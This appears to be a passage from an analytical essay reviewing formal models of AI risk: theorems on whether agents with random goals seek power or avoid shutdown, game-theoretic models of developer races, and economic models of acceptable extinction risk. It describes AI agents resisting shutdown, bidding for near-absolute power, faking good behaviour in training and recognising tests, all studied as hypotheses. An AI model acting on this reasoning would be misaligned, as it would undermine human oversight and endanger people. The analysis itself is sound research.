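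Nobody expects this to work on a sophisticated agent, which would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much the same. But an agent that lumps those states together isn't choosing by the number of states, so the count gives no reason to expect it to avoid ordinary shutdown either. A defender of the theorem could reply that goals are usually about the ways states of the outside world differ, not the ways sheep-counting states differ. For example, an agent that wants to cure a disease or make money will find nothing useful in Dreamland. This seems right to me for most useful goals, but it relies on a claim about which goals agents will have, rather than on the count.

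Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the agent. An agent that values shutdown most will choose shutdown, however many rearrangements of its values would have led it to do otherwise. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. He gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each extra crime adds more rearrangements of his values that favor crime. But the extra options don't make him noticeably more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't arrange his values at random. Thorstad thinks that an imperfectly trained superintelligent system could similarly learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

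### Gallow's doubts and Tarsney's more general proof

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad attacks, but still finds less support for Bostrom's view than Bostrom hoped for. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random and works out which choices a rational agent would then tend to make. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom expected, a bias towards keeping its present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering humans could close options because it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

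Christian Tarsney, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, replies to both Gallow and Thorstad in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He thinks the earlier theorems depend too much on the form of reward and environment they assume, so he instead uses a decision tree, in which a finite number of choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. The agent may value those outcomes in any way, and it maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

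Tarsney's "random agent" has a utility function drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the values of any outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. The first condition serves the same purpose as the orbits of Turner and colleagues. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). The strength of the result depends on which of several meanings we choose for "wider".

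| Position 1 gives more power than position 2 if its lotteries | How a random agent chooses between them |
|---|---|
| include all those of position 2, and some others | More likely to choose position 1 |
| surround those of position 2 on every side | Almost certain to choose position 1 |
| include all those of position 2 after relabelling outcomes, and some others | At least as likely to choose position 1 |
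| surround those of position 2 after relabelling outcomes | More likely to choose position 1 |

For an example of the first row, suppose one path lets the agent choose between outcomes A and B, while another also offers C. If C is its favorite, which happens one time in three, the agent takes the second path. Otherwise the paths are equally good and it tosses a coin. It therefore chooses the more powerful position with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

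For the second row, suppose there are three outcomes. In a weak position, the agent can give any one of them a 60% chance, with 20% for each of the others. In a stronger position, it can raise its chosen outcome to 80% and cut the others to 10% each. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others does better in the stronger position. Money or computing power might put an agent in a position like this, because they help with many aims.

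Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but points out that they have consequences. For example, an agent in the second case would accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position. With some idealisation, the results also cover survival. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, which a living agent could usually get by doing nothing, so staying alive never leaves an agent with less power.

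Real choices usually involve giving up some options to gain others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose in every case. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance. In the other, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

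| Agent | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of raising one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Which position most random agents choose depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of their goals. Many real choices are like this, so we may often be able to predict very little from the fact that power is useful.

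An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can do no better than this, whatever it values, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. Suppose an agent values gaining absolute power at 1, trying and failing at 0, and leaving things as they are at *v*. It will try if its chance of success is greater than *v*. If it already expects 0.9 from cooperating with people, it needs a better than 90% chance of success, but if it expects only 0.2, a 25% chance is enough.

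Tarsney therefore expects power-seeking to be easier to predict if some AI systems become capable enough to gain control of almost everything. It is harder to predict in a world of many competing agents, where a bid for power is risky and requires the agent to give up other things it values. Aschenbrenner's comparison of a misaligned AI with China assumed such a world.

Tarsney leaves open whether an agent that seeks power must take it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggests, they all have absolute power over the order. But if people want different things and refuse to give way, one person's power comes at least partly at another's expense. An agent might also intrinsically dislike seeking power, so we cannot claim that it is certain to do so.

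### From most goals to trained goals

The theorems show that an agent can have reason to avoid shutdown without any instinct for survival, and that "most goals" can have a precise meaning. They also show that rational agents don't always seek more power, because gaining power can be a detour from an agent's goal and many positions can't be ranked by power. Neither Thorstad nor Tarsney disputes the proofs. Tarsney says he has given no argument for treating the goals of real AI systems as random or close to random.

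A small change to the shutdown example shows how much depends on this. Let *n* be the number of end states other than shutdown. Let *w* be how many times likelier training is to produce an agent that ranks shutdown first than one that ranks any particular other end state first. The chance that a patient agent avoids shutdown is then

*n* / (*n* + *w*).

With *n* = 3 and *w* = 1, it is 75%, as before. If training raises *w* to 27, it falls to 10%. With *w* still at 27 but 3,000 other end states, it rises to about 99%. The number of end states matters a lot if *w* stays fixed as the world gets larger, but hardly at all if *w* grows along with *n*.

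With his story about the old lady, Thorstad in effect claims that *w* grows. Someone brought up to be decent doesn't become more dangerous each time we think of another crime, because the same values rule out all of them. Krakovna and Kramar in effect assume that *w* is 1 in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason *w* might be even lower. If a system with misaligned goals behaved well during training to avoid punishment, it would earn high reward, which would reinforce those goals.

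Experiments can help estimate something like *w*. Researchers could train systems to accept shutdown, put them in unfamiliar situations where resisting would serve their task, and measure how often they still accept it. If the systems kept accepting shutdown as they became more capable, Thorstad's view would gain support. If they often resisted, Krakovna and Kramar's assumption would look more realistic. A system that recognised the experiment as a test could still spoil the result, the same difficulty Carlsmith raised about alignment.

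Even a good estimate wouldn't settle how much power an agent would seek, and refusing to shut down is much less extreme than disempowering humanity. Tarsney's work on near-absolute power narrows that gap for an agent that has the opportunity and doesn't much value what it would get by cooperating. He adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. Thorstad and Soares could both accept every theorem described here and still disagree as widely as before about how hard alignment is.

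## A game-theoretic model of a race between developers

Carlsmith expects developers to release unsafe systems partly because of pressure from rivals. This argument is often made informally. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a firm that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. We can infer from this that competition makes unsafe releases more likely, but not how the effect depends on the number of developers, their hostility to each other or what they know about each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a game in which the effect of each factor can be calculated exactly.

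### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If that level is *s*, the AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

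A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues do not define the disaster further, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that valuing it at 0 for everyone means it hurts all the teams equally.

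The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by 1, which is enough to overtake any completely safe rival if μ is 0.5 but seldom changes the winner if μ is 10.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The table gives their results for two teams.

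| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | μ/(2*e*) | 1 − μ/(2*e*) if μ < 2*e*, otherwise 0 |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*e* + 1) | 1 − 2μ/(3(*e* + 1)) if μ < *e* + 1, otherwise (*e* + 1)²/(3μ²) |
| Both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(3*e*) if μ < *e*, otherwise *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²) |

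Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team does not know its own capability was close to the real situation in 2013, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

Entering some values shows how the risk moves.

| Enmity *e* | μ | Teams know neither capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
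| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Economists use the term comparative statics for changing one input to a model and seeing how the outcome changes. Some results match what most people would guess. The risk falls as μ rises, because a team then gains less by cutting corners, and it also falls when the teams are less hostile.

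Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger increases the more the teams know, but their formulas show that this is not always true, as they acknowledge later in the paper. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 1, teams that know each other's capabilities as well as their own face a lower risk than teams that know only their own.

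### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* at 1 and μ at 2. If neither knows anything about capabilities, each has an even chance of winning. If a team cut its safety level *s* by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.005. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth nothing, so the team would gain 0.005 × *s*. But it would also add a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. Since *s* is at most 1, the gain never exceeds the loss, and both teams choose complete safety.

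In the next version of the model, each team knows its own capability. A team with a capability of 0.2 has only a 10% chance of winning, so cutting safety by 0.01 lowers its expected payoff by just 0.001. Weak teams therefore take large risks, which brings their scores closer to those of strong teams. Capabilities range from 0 to 2, but equilibrium scores range only from 0 to 1. Because scores are spread over half the range, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by 0.01 instead of 0.005, so strong teams reduce safety too. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, although it would have chosen complete safety if no team had known its own or its rivals' capabilities.

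When both capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap between them. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The laggard can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and winning would then be worth roughly *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard therefore gains by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, and the leader has to lower its safety to Δ/*e* to prevent this. If *e* is 1 and the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.4, the leader can choose complete safety.

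When teams know each other's capabilities, uneven races are safe and close races are very dangerous, so the average risk depends on how often races are close. When μ is large and teams know only their own capabilities, a disaster requires both teams to be weak, because even the winner must be weak. The probability of this is inversely proportional to the square of μ. If teams know both capabilities, a disaster requires only that the capabilities be close, and the probability of this is roughly inversely proportional to μ. With *e* at 1, doubling μ from 4 to 8 cuts the risk from 8.3% to 2.1% when teams know only their own capabilities, but from 22.9% to 12.0% when they know both.

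In this game, adding teams can either raise or lower the risk. It always raises the risk when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, and when they know every team's capabilities. If they know only their own and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when μ is 5. When μ is 5, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

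The prose argument includes none of this and doesn't distinguish a close race from an uneven one. The model also leads Armstrong and colleagues to an unusual suggestion, that teams be encouraged to keep their knowledge private when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They warn, though, that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 game, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, two states compete, and a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

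1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)).

They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As *m* grows without limit, the effect of luck disappears and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Knowing nothing is still never more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability. But with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, knowing both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when *m* is above about 6, and safer when *m* is below that. The original result depended on close rivals being able to win for certain with a tiny cut in safety. If luck plays a large part, a tiny cut hardly changes their chances, so they have less reason to make it.

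Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. In the late 1950s, for example, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible public information might have prevented this race. But they chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are only weak evidence that its mechanism drives real races.

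In a model by Stafford and colleagues, a larger gap between the rivals raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. In the 2013 game, by contrast, a larger gap never makes the leader less safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### Letting the rivals respond to each other

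The teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't react to their rivals. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep improving a technology until they decide to stop for good. The leading firm's progress creates a risk of disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a level of technology that neither will go beyond in any equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. But if firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes.

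Faster news about a rival doesn't always help firms stop racing. A firm that suspects its rival would never stop is tempted to keep racing until it sees the rival stop, and quick detection makes waiting less risky. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. With time measured in units of the average wait for a disaster during a race, both firms can agree to stop at once when news takes an average of 3 units to arrive, but not when it takes 1 unit. Stopping at once becomes worthwhile again only when the average delay is below about 0.56 units.

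In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let the firms slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, they can keep to the pace of safety research. In between, they may race or keep to that pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

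Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and each firm can hide a new model for a year before releasing it, a firm that secretly races will be half a year's top-speed progress ahead when its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can therefore hold to a safe pace only if the delay before release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten this delay by letting outside evaluators track their internal work. This is the opposite of the 2013 advice to keep knowledge private, because here knowing about each other's progress lets firms enforce restraint on each other.

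Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers laboratories that share their research as well as information about their capabilities. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added. They would then slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, omit some research and also help foreign rivals. In Gan's model, the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not slow the race, because it leaves each laboratory free to choose its speed.

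These models also differ on whether the threat of disaster restrains a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher risk of disaster makes restraint easier to sustain. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the winner gains a large advantage, the players race however bad the shared catastrophe would be. Both results can be correct, because the first model varies the probability of disaster and the second varies its severity.

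### Why the risk figures are not forecasts

The percentages in these models depend on inputs that nobody has measured, such as the value of μ for real AI companies. With two fully informed teams and *e* at 1, the 2013 formula gives a 97% risk if μ is 0.1 and a 5% risk if μ is 20. It is also unknown whether adding one unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit.

Gan's model has more realistic units, but its results still aren't estimates. In the model, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the 75% is an input to the model. Gan then chose the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would put half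 their computing power into research, as that example assumed. Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario.

The comparative statics are more useful, because they don't require anyone to know the exact inputs. For example, greater enmity never makes the race safer in either the 2013 game or the version with luck. But even the direction of an effect can depend on how dangerous AI is without precautions. The 2013 game assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. LeCun would reject that, so suppose instead that such a team has a one in 1,000 chance of causing one, and that the chance falls steadily to zero as the team becomes completely safe.

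With *e* at 1 and μ at 2, teams that don't know their rival's capability now drop all their precautions, because the chance of an accident is tiny compared with the value of winning. The risk is then 0.1%, whether or not they know their own capability. When both capabilities are public, the leader can still take some precautions without losing, which lowers the risk to about 0.04%. Public knowledge was previously the most dangerous condition at these values of *e* and μ, and it is now the safest. LeCun and Yampolskiy could therefore agree on how developers compete and still disagree about whether developers should publish what their systems can do.

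## Growth models that take the chance of catastrophe as given

The race models leave users to decide how dangerous careless development is, and LeCun and Yampolskiy would give very different answers. Economists have built other models that take such an answer as given, and use them to study how to respond. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, assumes that AI would speed up economic growth but might kill everyone, and works out when the growth is worth the risk. He aims to show which considerations matter most, and doesn't claim to give an exact answer because nobody can measure the inputs precisely.

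### The largest risk worth taking

In one version of the model, society decides once whether to adopt AI. Let V₀ be the value of the future without AI, V₁ its value with AI if all goes well, and *d* the chance that AI kills everyone as soon as society adopts it. Extinction has a value of 0. Adopting AI is worthwhile only if

(1 − *d*)V₁ ≥ V₀,

so the largest acceptable risk is

*d*\* = 1 − V₀/V₁.

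For example, if AI would make the future 25% more valuable, the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%.

How much growth adds to the value of the future depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. If someone's consumption doubles, the value to them of an extra dollar falls to a half of what it was when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2, and an eighth when γ is 3. The case where γ is 1 is called log utility.

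Jones also has to put a value on being alive. American policymakers typically value the life of a 40-year-old at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. If we call today's consumption 1 and set γ to 2, the value of a year with consumption *c* is 7 − 1/*c*. This value is 6 today and never exceeds 7, however rich people become.

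Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and with AI it grows by 10%. Jones discounts the future by 2% a year, half of it for a 1% annual death rate. Adding up all future years gives

V₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

V₁ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

and *d*\* is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The table gives Jones's results for other cases. Its first row uses a γ of 1.01, which is very close to log utility.

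| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption raises the value of the future only from 325 to 350, because ordinary growth would already bring people close to the ceiling on utility. Log utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and sees it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1.

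Longer lives matter much more to a cautious society than greater wealth. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths also mean a larger population, and his measure of welfare includes the additional people.

Jones acknowledges that 10% growth is a generous assumption, since American growth has averaged about 2% for 150 years. With 5% growth instead, the largest acceptable risk at a γ of 2 falls from 4.9% to 3.2%. In a later paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that the large gains will come late because they require automating nearly every step in production. The risks may come sooner, because someone could use an AI that is superhuman at just one task to attack a weak point such as the financial system.

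### Stopping after a few years

Jones also considers a society that can use AI for a while and then stop. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of extinction. If that chance is 1%, society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. At that point, the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction equals the gain from 10% growth.

With log utility, society stops after 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With a γ of 2, a year of life gains value much faster as people get richer, so society stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% risk. With a γ of 3, it stops after 2.4 years and accepts a 2% risk.

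If the annual risk is 2%, society should never start using AI in any of these three cases for γ, because it should use AI only while a year of life is worth less than five times annual consumption, and a year is already worth six times. With log utility, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% therefore reduces the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

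### Choosing inputs to match an expert's total

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the risk into steps before asking how much of it to accept. Their model is about transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. It has four inputs: the chance that this AI arrives in the period considered (p₁), that it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that an AI with good goals at first is not corrigible (p₄), meaning that it would resist correction if those goals later proved wrong. The probability of doom is

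p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The second term covers an AI that starts out safe and becomes dangerous later, the route that was missing from Baum and colleagues' tree.

Growiec and Prettner then chose values of the four inputs that roughly reproduce well-known people's stated estimates.

| Person whose estimate they matched | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Result | Stated estimate | Chance of a good takeover |
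|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% | above 95% | 0% |
| Dan Hendrycks | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 85% | above 80% | 0.9% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 73% | 70% | 3% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 50% | 15% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 20% | 6% |
| Dario Amodei | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 10–25% | 10.5% |
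| Elon Musk | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 10–20% | 65% |
| Superforecasters | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | 0.38% | 1.6% |
| Yann LeCun | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | below 0.01% | 0.5% |

The last column, calculated from their inputs, is the chance that AI takes over and stays both aligned and corrigible. They expect explosive growth only in this outcome, because they think human decision-making would otherwise slow the economy down. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want people to stay in control, would say that this makes the benefit depend on the danger, which is AI taking over.

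None of this is independent evidence about the probability of catastrophe. The results match the stated estimates because Growiec and Prettner chose the inputs to make them match, and many other sets of inputs would work equally well. They say that readers should not attribute the inputs to the people named, and they decline to make predictions. To their knowledge, nobody had asked experts for these four probabilities, although Carlsmith's reviewers had answered questions about a similar breakdown.

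The table does show that very different views can produce similar totals. The inputs for Bengio and Musk give similar chances of doom, but the chance of a good takeover is 6% in one case and 65% in the other. Someone deciding whether the benefits justify the risk would need to know that chance too.

In their main case, Growiec and Prettner assume 30% growth after an AI takeover, a 3% discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.5. Society should then accept at most a 0.28% chance of extinction at the moment of takeover. If extinction is certain but delayed, society should accept AI only if extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. With log utility, these limits are 45% and 42 years.

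Growiec and Prettner's largest acceptable risk, 0.28%, is far lower than any in Jones's table, even though they assume growth faster than 10% and a lower risk aversion than his middle row. Much of the difference comes from the value each model assigns to being alive. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level, as if a person who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value with their other assumptions raises the largest acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

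### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

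His main estimate is that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It depends on these assumptions:

- The risk of extinction is 1% without any spending, and it comes at the end of the ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

This spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount would be 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk were 0.5%, and 23.2% if it were 2%. Giving weight to a future population as large as the present one raises the main estimate to 29.5%.

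Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

A higher p(doom) doesn't always justify more spending on safety research. With Jones's main assumptions about cost, spending is worthwhile only if it could lower the risk by at least about 0.12 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would therefore spend nothing, and so would someone who puts it at 99.9% but thinks safety research could lower it by only 0.1 percentage points.

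Growiec and Prettner conclude that society should spend heavily even if LeCun is right about the risk. They find that a society with log utility would give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove the risk in his scenario, and 25% with their main growth and discount rates. But these figures set p₃ and p₄ to 0.01, which gives a 2% chance of doom once AI has taken over. Their table puts the chance of a takeover in LeCun's scenario at only 0.5%. Allowing for that reduces the 25% to about 0.14%.

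### Two people who agree on a 2% risk

Suppose Ruth and Tom have settled their dispute about containment. Both now think that AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% and carry a one-time 2% risk of extinction. They also accept the rest of Jones's first model, including his value for a year of life today, but Ruth's γ is 2 and Tom's is 3.

| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future without AI | 325.0 | 316.7 |
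| Value with AI if all goes well | 341.7 | 322.7 |
| Value with AI after allowing for the 2% risk | 334.8 | 316.3 |
| Decision | Adopt AI | Refuse |

Evidence about AI could still lead Ruth and Tom to the same decision if it moved the risk below 1.9% or above 4.9%. Between those figures, they have to argue about how much extra consumption is worth to people who are already well off. Economists estimate γ from the choices people make about money and work, but whether those choices should guide a decision about extinction is a separate question, which Growiec and Prettner call "uncharted territory".

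Jones points out that waiting may be better if safety work can lower the risk. Suppose Ruth and Tom agree that a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. Waiting is then worth 333.4 to Ruth, slightly less than adopting AI now. For Tom it is worth 317.3, more than either adopting AI now or never adopting it. Ruth would therefore oppose the delay and Tom would support it, even though they agree on what it would achieve.

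People can also disagree about how much the future matters. Suppose two people both have a γ of 3 and expect AI to bring infinite consumption at once. One discounts the future at Jones's usual rate of 2% a year and would accept a risk of up to 2.6%. The other discounts at 0.55%, giving later generations more weight, and would accept at most 0.9%. If both put the risk at 2%, the first would accept it and the second would not.

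But caring more about the future doesn't always make people more cautious. If AI also halves the death rate, the person who discounts less would accept a risk of up to 91%, because the gain from longer lives and a growing population then continues almost undiminished into the distant future. Someone who cares about future people but doesn't think a larger population is better in itself could reject that result.

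In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) deliberately considers only people who are already alive, and says that a complete judgement would also have to consider future generations. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now living will die without some great medical advance. If a person has 40 years left and safe superintelligence would give them 1,000, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 96%. His models also include factors such as safety progress and the declining value of extra years, and he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. So a person could share Soares's estimate of the danger and still want to build superintelligence.

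### Who bears the risk and who agrees to it

Jones's model has a single planner who adds up everyone's welfare. In the example, AI raises Ruth's welfare by 9.8 units and lowers Tom's by 0.4, so the planner would adopt it. Tom would then face a 2% chance of death that he had refused, for a benefit that matters mostly to Ruth.

Differences in wealth have a similar effect. In the version where society can stop, with a γ of 2 and an annual risk of 2%, an American with average consumption would refuse to start. Someone who consumes half as much would accept, because they value a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption, below the limit of five. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. But his model assumes everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, and a poor person has much less reason to accept the gamble if most of the gains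 go to the owners of AI companies.

The model also leaves out how society would make the choice. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide for everyone. They think these people may be unusually willing to take existential risks, and may also feel that their rivals leave them no choice. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

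The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to others making such a decision for him. In *Full speed ahead*, he observes that his chance, at 58, of living to 65 depends more on Amodei than on almost anyone else. He calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weak on this point, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, and nobody has asked most of the people whose lives are at stake.

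A pause in AI development would also impose deaths on people who haven't agreed to them if it delayed cures that would have saved them. That is a serious harm, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid both pausing and taking the risk of going ahead. But survivors of a pause can change their minds, whereas extinction takes the choice away from everyone, including people not yet born. Jones treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, so his calculation leaves out part of this difference. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

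## Whether a solvable model can test an argument for extinction

Jones's model assumes a chance that AI kills everyone, so it can't be used to find out whether AI would. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) list several conditions a model must meet to test an argument that AI would cause extinction. They suspect that a model meeting all of them may be too complicated to solve.

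### The hypothesis and an argument for it

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, an AI agent that earned points for hitting targets kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. Kovarik and colleagues examine a much stronger hypothesis, that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction. They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and take no position on whether it is true.

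The hypothesis is narrower than its name suggests, because it concerns an AI with unlimited power to achieve its goal. It doesn't cover whether anyone could build such an AI or how much power would be dangerous, so LeCun could accept it and still put the risk below 0.01%.

Kovarik and colleagues work from an argument with four steps:

1. People will specify their goals imperfectly, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
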